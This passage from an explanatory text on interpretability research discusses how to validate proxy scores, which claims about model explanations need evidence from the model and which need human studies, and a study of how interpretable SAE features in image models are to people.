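Schuff and colleagues recommend retesting proxies periodically and reporting several scores without averaging them. They would put a system in the top group if every system that beats it on one score does worse on another. Developers then gain less from raising one score while lowering the rest, although a system can still reach the top group by excelling on a single score. A new benchmark also needs a grace period, because nobody can validate its score until there are enough systems to compare.

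### Which claims need people?

Whether a computational check is enough depends on what the researcher claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Without this word, the classifier would change its answer | The model |
| The model adds numbers along two parallel paths | The model, including its activations |
| People find the explanation clear | People |
| Doctors make better diagnoses with the explanation | Doctors, doing the real task |
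| People can predict the model better with the explanation | People and the model |
| People predict the model better because the explanation is correct | People, and explanations whose correctness the researcher controls |

Participants' ratings add no evidence for claims about the model alone, even if the computational checks are weak. In that case, researchers need a stronger check, such as intervening on the activations or running a test on a model built to follow a known rule. Testing claims about diagnoses doesn't require access to the model's internals, because those claims don't imply that the explanations are correct.

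Claims that an explanation helps people understand a model need evidence from both computational checks and studies with people. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about SAE features in six image models. Participants predicted where a feature would activate in a new image, or described what it represented. The four general-purpose models were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images. Performance on standard benchmarks didn't correlate with interpretability, so it couldn't have been used as a proxy for it.

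That is still a small number of responses compared with the millions of features in some SAEs. A researcher could compute scores for every feature and have people test a random sample to estimate how reliable the scores are for the rest. The estimate would apply only to the methods that produced those features, so a new method would need a new sample.
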